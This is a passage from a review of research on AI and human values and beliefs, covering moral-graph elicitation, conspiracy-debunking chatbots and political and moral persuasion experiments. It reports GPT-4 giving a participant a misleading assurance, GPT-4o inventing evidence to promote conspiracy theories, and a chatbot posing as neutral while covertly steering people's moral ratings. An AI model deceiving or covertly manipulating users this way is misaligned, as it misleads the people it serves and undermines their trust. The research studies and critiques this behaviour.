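GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant gave a rule or slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protects. If they struggled to answer, it could ask for a story from their own life or one about someone they admired. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

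One participant first said that the girl shouldn't have an abortion because it would be murder. Under questioning, she said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, but that she had since matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. In a card called "Religious Adherence", GPT-4 instructed ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs. She objected that this should apply only to Christians, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion.

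GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. She objected again, got a similar answer, and finally accepted the card "but only with fellow Christians". Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success in getting beneath an ideological statement. But GPT-4's assurance was misleading, since the card went into a graph intended for a shared model, and the card's wording, which never changed, still covered the religions she had refused to support.

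The system also merges cards. Before showing a participant their new card, it searches for similar ones, and a language model judges whether people following either card would attend to exactly the same things. If so, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. 95% of participants felt their merged card represented them well.

### Judging a change

Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other value in that context. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters. They describe each context in a short phrase, such as "when advising someone in distress".

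GPT-4 writes a story about a fictional person who moves from one value to another. In one example, the person used to rely on discipline to motivate a child because they wanted to foster a sense of achievement. They come to see that curiosity can be a more powerful way to foster it. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser.

A change from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment would not count as a change to a wiser value, because the person has decided that something different matters. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a "shift in focus".

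If most voters agree that a change is a gain in wisdom, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. It leaves the arrow out if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a 2023 report on the same trial, the system left out only 2 of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes for this reason.

### Ranking four values by hand

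The system ranks the values with PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages. Suppose voters on the homework question have accepted three changes:

- from enforcing rules to igniting curiosity
- from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity
- from igniting curiosity to understanding what troubles the child

Every value starts with 1 point and passes 85% of its total score (the usual setting) along its outgoing arrow. A value with several outgoing arrows would split that amount between them.

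| Value | Incoming arrows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing rules | 0 | 1 |
| Instilling discipline | 0 | 1 |
| Igniting curiosity | 2 | 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.7 |
| Understanding the child | 1 | 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 ≈ 3.3 |

The full algorithm rescales the scores to add up to one, which doesn't affect the order. "Curiosity" has more incoming arrows, but "understanding the child" ranks first because curiosity's support passes on to it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals, instead of holding a direct vote.

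A single arrow can also change which value wins. If voters had rejected the last change, "understanding the child" would have scored 1 and "curiosity" would have won. If they had accepted that change and one more, from "understanding the child" to a fifth value, the fifth value would have won with 3.8 points. The trial's graph had 100 arrows, and 500 people judging three stories each make 1,500 judgements, so an arrow had at most 15 votes on average.

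The ranking also assumes that gains in wisdom add up across comparisons, since nobody in this example has directly compared enforcing rules with understanding the child. Klingefjord and colleagues think their data support this assumption over one step, but say it needs more research.

### The trial with 500 Americans

The participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and took a median of 15 minutes. They produced 85 distinct values. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, 75% had gained respect for other participants, and 71% said it had clarified their thinking. People whose opening message was more ideological felt just as well represented as the others.

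Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on Pol.is, a platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's. Researchers had previously used Pol.is to collect principles from the public for an AI model. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question about legitimacy. Some of that advantage may come from having a chatbot ask people about their lives for several minutes, regardless of how the answers are used.

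The 89% who found the result fair are harder to interpret, because the paper describes the question they answered in two ways. According to the main text, participants saw their own value placed between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether that position was fair. According to an appendix, people whose value had lost said whether they endorsed the winner ahead of their own. Someone could easily call the position fair and still prefer their own value, just as a voter can accept an election result and still prefer the losing candidate.

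The finding on direct experience comes from the abortion question. A language model found 60 conversations in which the participant said they had had an abortion or considered one. These conversations produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations, or about 13. As the researchers added more votes to the graph, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

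This example is encouraging because a value reached the top without anyone appointing experts in advance. But it is one value on one question, and the researchers picked it because it was the most common in that group. The example isn't enough to support the claim in the paper's abstract that expert values "often" rise to the top.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values carry over to new situations. Participants chose which values would be wise for their question, picking cards from the same question 38.2% of the time they saw them and cards from the other two questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. It could also mean that many cards are vague enough to suit almost anything, which would count against the claim that the cards give more specific guidance than general principles.

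None of these figures shows that anyone's own values changed, because the trial, unlike experiments on persuasion, did not compare people's views before and after the conversation. A person who says the interview clarified their thinking might have put an old value into words or formed a new one on the spot. Agreeing that a fictional parent became wiser is also different from endorsing a change in one's own values. The trial shows that people will readily judge whether a change of values is an improvement, and that they mostly agree when GPT-4 has written the story.

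### The case against preferences

Klingefjord and colleagues want to collect these judgements because they think people's values improve over a lifetime, as people face new situations and notice things they had overlooked. Averaging everyone's present values would discard this learning and produce "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They take from Taylor the idea that people can recognise a change as an improvement without having a final theory of what is good. They take from the philosopher Ruth Chang the idea that people can use a more comprehensive value to decide when each of two conflicting values should come first. For example, someone might use respect for the listener to decide when to put honesty before tact.

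*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly against treating preferences as the target of alignment. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason, so it offers little guidance on new options. Sometimes people have no ranking to give, as might happen when someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. An AI system that assumes a complete ranking will favour one of these before the person has formed a preference.

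Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI system can handle some changes in preferences. If someone is only learning what they like, as in Chan and colleagues' bandit model, the system can aim at what they would want once informed. But people's values also change through drift, by deliberate choice, or because they have adapted to oppressive circumstances. In these cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. A system that serves whatever the person wants at the moment may shift those wants in undesirable ways.

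Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align an assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to agree on. A good assistant would still learn each user's preferences, but it would leave hard choices to the user and let their values change through reflection without manipulating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Moral Graph Elicitation as a step in this direction. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also questions whether matching people's preferences is enough to match their values.

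However, Moral Graph Elicitation excludes shifts in focus by design, such as when a parent stops worrying about achievement and starts to care more about a happy home. These shifts are close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call genuine value change, where it is least clear how an assistant should help.

### Objections and replies

GPT-4 words both the values and the stories, and it is instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Wide agreement might therefore reflect good storytelling. People seem to like how language models write about morality. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an experiment in which 501 US adults rated GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations as more correct and trustworthy than those of other participants.

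Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the model's biases could affect the result and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using true stories from participants' conversations instead. Researchers could also write equally persuasive stories in both directions and show them to different people. In the reverse story, a parent who had relied on curiosity might learn that it fades without discipline. If most readers approved of both changes, the arrows would be weak evidence of which value is wiser.

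A second worry is that a majority can approve a foolish change. Klingefjord and colleagues partly address this by having voters read a reason before judging, leaving out contested arrows, and using PageRank, which can raise a value that few people hold. But by their own definition, a value is wiser if someone who has learned to live by it no longer needs the old one. Many voters will not have lived by either value, so they are guessing how the change would turn out. Klingefjord and colleagues also admit that voters may not understand "wiser" in the intended sense. For conflicts over power, where no value satisfies both sides, they suggest separate models for different groups, or another method such as voting.

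Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a very capable AI system will one day be able to extend the graph itself, with people checking each new arrow, which would raise the stakes. A commenter on the forum post *New paper on aligning AI with human values* warned against letting a model's proposed changes to the graph form a feedback loop. The Meaning Alignment Institute sets three conditions for this to work. The AI must not be able to make just any change sound good, people must still be able to check its reasoning, and a series of sound steps must not lead to a bizarre result. The last condition is difficult to check one arrow at a time, because someone could approve ten small changes and still be appalled by where they lead. Reviewers would also have to compare the last value directly with the first.

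### From graphs to constitutions

Klingefjord and colleagues had not trained a model on a moral graph when they published. Klingefjord later raised $5,550 towards fine-tuning an open model (*Wise AI*). *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which brought together researchers from both the moral graph paper and the critique of preferences, still left open whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI agent.

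*Full-Stack Alignment* calls for "thick models of value", which record why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values. Edelman and colleagues object to preferences because a ranking can't distinguish a value from an addiction or social pressure. They also object to plain-text principles such as "be helpful", which gives an assistant no clear guidance when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

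Edelman and colleagues propose, among other things, an assistant that helps people work out their values. If a user says they want to live healthily, it would ask what they care about in health before trying to improve their test results. The answer might be vitality and the joy of moving. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to tell reliably whether such an assistant is giving real moral help or subtly manipulating the user. They also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

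Considered values could also shape an AI model's constitution, a document its developer uses in training that describes how the model should behave. Anthropic's version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), credits several Claude models as co-authors and thanks outside reviewers. Anthropic also consulted experts in areas where AI poses higher risks and expects the document to change over time, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026).

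In the discussion under Jain and Bridgers's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), a post about combining human and AI judgement to oversee AI systems, Bridgers suggested a way to involve people more closely. Carefully selected and trained people could answer and debate questions, and an AI system would turn their answers into a draft constitution and show how it would apply in different scenarios. The people would criticise the draft, which could expose values the system had missed or exceptions they had forgotten to mention. The system would revise the draft, but could challenge criticisms that seemed inconsistent with what they had said before.

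This would fill a gap in the moral graph trial, whose participants never saw how a model trained on their values would behave. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have real consequences that some people dislike. Bridgers's proposal is only a sketch, and it gives the AI system a good deal of influence, because a system that points out people's contradictions also chooses which ones to raise, as in Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues' abortion dialogue.

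## Correcting factual beliefs in conversation

When a conversation changes a person's factual beliefs, researchers can check the new beliefs against the evidence. Readers of GPT-4's stories had no such check and had to judge for themselves whether a parent who gave up discipline for curiosity had become wiser. In much of the research on correcting factual beliefs, chatbots argue with people who believe conspiracy theories, following a design introduced in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024).

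Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by needs such as control or certainty. If they are right, counter-evidence should do little to change these beliefs. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that earlier corrections had failed because people believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal often doesn't address the evidence that convinced a particular person.

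### Answering the reasons a person gives

The experiment had four steps:

1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
3. The model received the participant's reasons and rating, along with instructions to argue them out of the theory. The two exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average.
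4. The participant rated the same sentence again.

A control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The analysis included only people who had rated their theory at 50 or higher.

In the first experiment, with 774 Americans, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Belief fell about 21% from its starting level in the treatment group, compared with 1% in the control group. About 27% of the treatment group finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. A second experiment, which asked for the theory in slightly different words, found a difference of 12.3 points. People who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved less, by about 6 points.

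The researchers contacted the first group again after 10 days and after two months and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims, taken from representative conversations, and rated 127 true and one misleading. Of the participants, 1.2% had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. The model had the same instructions to argue against these, but belief in them did not fall significantly, and this result differed significantly from the one for the other theories. With so few people, the estimate is too imprecise to show that the model does not weaken true beliefs.

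The conversations also affected what people said they would do. People in the treatment group were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their interest in joining protests in support of the theory didn't change significantly, though it was low to begin with.

In 2026 the journal *Science* issued a warning about the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the published analysis did not match those in the text, and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. The figures above are the original ones. The corrected files that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026 contain 748 and 1,346 participants, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found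 AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

### Which ingredient matters

A model that argues people out of a belief might succeed because of its evidence, its patience, its apparent neutrality or the amount of text it writes. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied these factors one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 US adults.

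| Model | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Nothing | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 | Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 | Told the AI to be brief, which halved its replies | 13.8 |
| GPT-4 | Presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 | Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
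| GPT-5.2 | Nothing | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Had the AI discuss something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only removing evidence and reasoning made a large difference. Without them, the model still told people that their theory was false, but relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking a believer to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

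The experiments could have missed small effects. With GPT-4, each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so warmth or apparent neutrality could still help somewhat. The instruction to avoid evidence removed sources and precise detail, among other things, so the experiment can't show which of these people responded to.

Two of the rows are encouraging for anyone designing a communication policy, because they suggest that a system can work without its designer hiding what it does. An AI that aimed only to inform people changed their beliefs about as much as one that aimed to persuade them, and announcing the AI's purpose did not detectably weaken the effect.

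Trust in the source seems to matter less than evidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are AI. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, the effect grew by about 2 points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI, but it was still nearly 11 points among people with well below average trust.

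Appealing to people's values added little as well. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. One version of the chatbot tailored its replies to the information people relied on, and another to their values. Both versions also checked the facts, and both reduced belief, with no significant difference between them.

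When an event has just happened and few facts are available, facts may not fully explain why conversations with an AI reduce false beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes conversations about the 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump, which some Democrats thought was faked and some Republicans thought was an inside job. The conversations lowered belief more than a fact sheet did. Two months later, after a second attempt, people who had talked to the chatbot were half as likely as the others to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. Rebuttals about the first attempt couldn't refute claims about the second, so these people had probably become more cautious about such claims in general. An analysis of the language in the conversations supports this explanation, because it found that the AI had encouraged critical thinking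 and caution as well as correcting facts.

### Evidence that isn't true

If evidence is mainly what changes people's beliefs, false evidence might change them too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued against the theory or one that argued for it and was allowed to lie.

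The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

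People would not have known from their impressions of the conversation that they were being misled. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the arguments as stronger than the other group did (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and reported learning more new information (6.2 out of 10, compared with 5.1). Their trust in AI also rose more. A developer choosing between the two chatbots by ratings like these would have picked the one that misled people.

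After the experiment, another conversation corrected the false claims, and belief in the conspiracy dropped below its starting level. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. Debunking also produced more large shifts in belief, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for the conspiracy.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made a large difference. With that instruction, it raised belief by 4.6 points when arguing for a conspiracy and still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against one. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies.

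The remaining 4.6 points suggest that checking claims one by one can miss misleading advice. A fact-check found about nine in ten of the participants' theories false, yet a model that made mostly accurate statements still moved people towards them. A few false claims may explain some of this, but an adviser can also mislead people by choosing which true things to mention.

### How persuasion training affects accuracy

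In those experiments, researchers told the models to mislead people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that accuracy can fall even when nobody asks for falsehoods. They had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

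Each model used one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral outlook and other methods from persuasion research were less effective than supplying facts. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. Giving the models information about the individual, or training them with it, added only about 0.4 points.

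People can raise their own reasons during a conversation even if the model didn't receive them beforehand, so that last result doesn't necessarily conflict with the idea that conversations about conspiracies work by addressing those reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, while the single message in *Just the Facts* kept about 79% of the conversation's effect. The difference may be that the message in *Just the Facts* already answered the participant's own account of the theory.

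Hackenburg and colleagues then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and confirmed that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The table gives the effect of each change in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
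|---|---|---|
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect on opinion (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling the largest Llama model to invent information, instead of just to use information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

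The top row describes a system that chose its replies only for their predicted persuasiveness. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This process neither rewarded nor penalised false statements.

The strategy of supplying facts also reduced accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o used it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. In those conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with about six claims and 16% on average.

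The falsehoods may not be what persuades people. Telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that a larger number of inaccurate claims increased persuasion. They lean towards the view that errors are a by-product of making many claims. If so, a developer could remove many of the errors without losing much of the persuasive effect, as happened when GPT-4o had to argue against conspiracy theories truthfully.

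The subject probably matters too. Someone arguing that the moon landing happened can draw on plenty of true evidence, while a model assigned a political position to defend may run short of it. After a month, 36% to 42% of the change in political opinion remained, whereas the change in conspiracy beliefs had hardly diminished after two months.

### Moving people and informing them

The earlier example of the two jobs shows what can go wrong when a system is scored on how much it changes people's minds. The person first preferred Job A, by 10 points to −5, because they believed its commute took 20 minutes. Suppose they were right, but a system convinces them that it takes an hour. They switch to Job B, which is 15 points worse by their own weights, and the system gets the maximum score for persuasion. A truthful system would not have changed their choice and would have scored zero.

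How much a person's belief should change depends on how wrong it was, so the size of the change can't measure success. A better score would compare the belief with the truth before and after the conversation, and penalise a system for changing a belief that was already true. Testing a system this way would require many participants whose beliefs are true, whereas the 2024 experiment included them only by accident. Even this score could miss harm by omission, such as when a system describes the commute accurately but never mentions that Job A pays $20,000 more.

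### Whether preferences follow the facts

Correcting a belief helps someone choose only if the preferences that rest on it change too. Most of these studies measured only the beliefs or only the preferences. The conspiracy experiments measured beliefs and, at most, a few intentions. Hackenburg and colleagues measured political opinions but not which underlying factual beliefs had changed.

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues came closer in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. They randomly assigned 1,224 US adults who believed such a theory to a debunking conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or to one of two control conditions. The conversation reduced belief in the theory, and people who started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably. The ADL, a US organisation that fights antisemitism and supported the study, describes the reduction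 in belief as durable.

This is consistent with some of the hostility resting on the false belief. But the researchers randomised the conversation, not the belief, so the conversation may have affected feelings in some other way. Someone who has just read a rebuttal of an antisemitic theory may also realise which answer to the next question would look better. And a favourable opinion does not necessarily change choices such as whom to hire or vote for.

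Researchers could test whether a preference depends on a factual belief by asking people in advance what they would want if the belief turned out to be false. Someone might say they refuse a vaccine only because they think it contains a tracking device. If they stop believing this after a conversation with the AI and book an appointment, their preference has changed as they said it should. If they still refuse, the device may never have been their main reason, or they may have found another reason since, and the AI would have to ask which.

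## Chatbots that changed moral and political views

Two recent projects used chatbots to change people's judgements on questions that fact-checking can't settle, such as how far the law should restrict abortion or how wrong it is for a manager to promote a relative. At Stanford, an assistant questioned people about their political views and offered none of its own. In Hong Kong, a chatbot asked similar questions, but it had secret instructions to move each person's moral judgement in a particular direction. People's answers changed in both projects.

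### Socratic questions about guns and abortion

*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper that José Ramón Enríquez of Stanford released in October 2025, describes two preregistered experiments with about 5,000 participants on deliberation.io, an open-source platform for discussing public policy. Washington, D.C. was the first US city to use the platform, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

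The first experiment asked whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy guns. Braley (2025) set out the conditions in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, the project's public registration:

- In the Socratic dialogue, a language model asked open-ended questions about the participant's argument and gave no answers or opinions.
- In reflective writing, participants wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without any AI.
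- In emotional regulation, a model asked how the issue made them feel and suggested ways to manage the feeling, such as taking a neutral perspective.
- In grammar correction, a model improved their spelling and phrasing but did not comment on the argument.
- A last group just waited two minutes for a page to load.

Participants gave their positions on a slider from −5 to +5. The Socratic dialogue moved people with extreme positions towards the middle significantly more than writing, emotional regulation or grammar correction did. This helps to rule out the simpler explanations that people only needed time to think, which writing alone should have given them, or only needed to calm down, which emotional regulation should have helped them do.

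The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also endorsed fewer extreme comments and donated more across party lines. The donations are a useful check on the slider ratings, which cost people nothing, though the registered measure is only whether people were willing to donate, not how much.

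The effect was largest on abortion, where the two parties' supporters had agreed most to begin with. It was concentrated among people who started with little confidence in their view, were easily swayed by political leaders, or rarely talked to supporters of the other party. Only some of the effects lasted a month. The conversations barely affected views on issues people hadn't discussed. Participants felt as much in control of their opinions after the Socratic dialogue as in the other conditions.

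The preregistration protects less than usual against choosing outcomes after seeing the data. The registry lists 6 February 2025 as the start of the first intervention and 26 February as the registration date. Unless the listed start date was only planned and the experiment began later, it was under way before the researchers publicly committed to their analysis.

### Why questions might soften a view

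Asking people to argue for their opinion could easily have made them more extreme. Some psychologists think that people reasoning alone mostly look for justifications of what they already believe. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, an experiment with 1,173 Americans. People who reflected alone in writing ended up with slightly more extreme positions than people who watched an unrelated video. The difference was 0.14 in Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

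*Beyond argumentation* offers an explanation for the opposite result in its Socratic dialogues. An analysis of the transcripts found that people considered other perspectives more but did not make better arguments. That must have been unexpected, since the project was registered as an attempt to improve arguments, with their thoughtfulness as a primary outcome.

Li, Qian and colleagues used a similar chatbot to prepare people for a discussion in groups of three. The topics were work requirements for Medicaid, police use of live facial recognition, and federal funding for public broadcasting. The chatbot spent seven minutes helping each person state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. People who reflected in writing got the same three tasks as fixed instructions.

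Before the discussion, 30% of those who had talked to the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of the writers and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, ratings in the three groups had changed by almost the same amount (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale). The chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that talking to two other people would have produced anyway.

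Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot doesn't systematically steer people. The average direction of change also didn't differ between conditions. But everyone in the experiment later talked to other people, who could have corrected any influence from the chatbot. Someone who discusses politics only with an AI would not have that protection.

### A chatbot with a secret direction

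*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hong Kong experiment. Its results cover 53 people with an average age of 23. Each person read eight one-sentence descriptions of events, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated from 1 to 9 how immoral each event was and how much punishment the offender deserved. After each event they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the event again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight events once more.

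For four of the events, the chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to change the person's immorality rating. It argued for leniency if they had rated the event above 5 and for a stricter view if they had rated it below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four events, a control chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

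The table shows the average immorality ratings of the 26 people in the main analysis, who had events in all three conditions, and the effect sizes Teng and colleagues report.

| Condition | Before | Right after | Two weeks later | Reported *d*, right after | Reported *d*, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 1.576 | 2.069 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 0.735 | 1.038 |
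| Unrelated conversation | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | – | – |

The 2.069 comes from the paper's abstract, while its results section gives 2.269. Both figures look too high. The most common formula for *d* divides the change in the average by the pooled standard deviation. Applied to the published data, it gives about 0.95 at both times for the shift toward strictness, and 0.45 rising to 0.53 for the shift toward leniency. Those are still sizeable effects for five minutes of conversation, but they don't support the paper's claim that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. The paper's own tests don't support it either, since they found no significant difference between the second and third ratings.

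The abstract also says the effects did not extend to punishment, which is roughly right. Punishment ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversations (*d* = 0.305), but this overall effect had disappeared two weeks later. However, where the chatbot had argued for a stricter view, people wanted significantly more punishment at the follow-up than at the start. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions targeted only the immorality ratings.

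### How much of the change was persuasion

Because the chatbot argued against whatever the person had said, it nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Ratings also tend to drift that way by themselves, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who gives an event an 8 today may be in a severe mood, and is more likely to give it a 7 next time than a 9.

The study's overall measure of persuasion does not account for this well. It divides the change in a rating by the original rating. In the persuasion condition, any move in the chatbot's direction counts as positive, but in the control condition only increases do. Suppose two ratings drift from 8 to 7 and from 2 to 3 without any persuasion. In the persuasion condition, these changes score 0.125 and 0.5, an average of 0.31. In the control condition, they score −0.125 and 0.5, an average of 0.19. The persuasion condition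 would score higher even if the chatbot had no effect.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression in their supplement by comparing events that had started on the same side of the scale. The immediate effect held in both directions, so the conversations probably changed people's ratings. The evidence that the change lasted is weaker. Over the next two weeks, high ratings in the control condition also fell, while ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues read this as persistence, but the gap between the two conditions narrowed. The supplement does not compare the first rating with the one two weeks later for these matched events, which would show how much of the gap was left.

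Talking about cats is also a poor control for talking about a moral question. Five minutes of neutral discussion of the same events might have made people's ratings less extreme, as the Socratic dialogue did at Stanford. To isolate the effect of the hidden direction, some participants could have discussed them with a chatbot that had no target, and others with one that pushed them away from the middle.

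It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. Each event was described in a single sentence, and the chatbot was instructed to fill in missing details. When arguing for leniency, it was told to bring up the offender's motives and the pressures they were under. A participant might first picture a teacher who enjoys hitting children, then an exhausted one whose school expects it. They would then be applying the same values to a different event. A change in values should also affect how they judge events they never discussed with the chatbot.

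### The same questions with and without a target

Teng and colleagues published the instructions for both chatbots. They told the persuasion chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and "subtly influence" the user's rating. It should first restate the event without judging it, ask for the user's reasons, and offer a comparison. It should then add considerations that favour the chosen direction, mostly as questions, and end with another open question. It must never reveal the direction.

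In the case of the teacher and the ruler, the Hong Kong chatbot might ask someone who had rated the event 7 about the teacher's motives and whether the harm was reversible, and someone who had rated it 3 about the teacher's duties and what else the teacher could have done. These are all good questions that a Socratic assistant could ask, but the chatbot chose them based on which way they would move the person.

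| | Stanford assistant | Hong Kong chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ask open questions about the person's argument | Raise or lower a rating, mostly through questions |
| Did the AI take a side? | No | Yes, against the person's first rating |
| What could people tell? | The assistant was questioning their argument | The chatbot was discussing the event, but not which way it was pushing |
| Main measures | Positions, endorsed comments, donations, quality of argument | Ratings of immorality and punishment |
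| What lasted? | Some effects after a month | Changed immorality ratings after two weeks, with some doubt about the cause |

An AI with a gentle, questioning style is therefore not necessarily neutral. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes another chatbot that used reflective questions to get people to persuade themselves. This chatbot was one of several versions that presented the same facts in different styles, and each moved people roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing view.

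Teng and colleagues say their participants were unaware of the persuasion, but they inferred this from participants rating the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. They don't report asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds. A participant could have noticed that the chatbot kept making excuses for the teacher and still found it pleasant to talk to.

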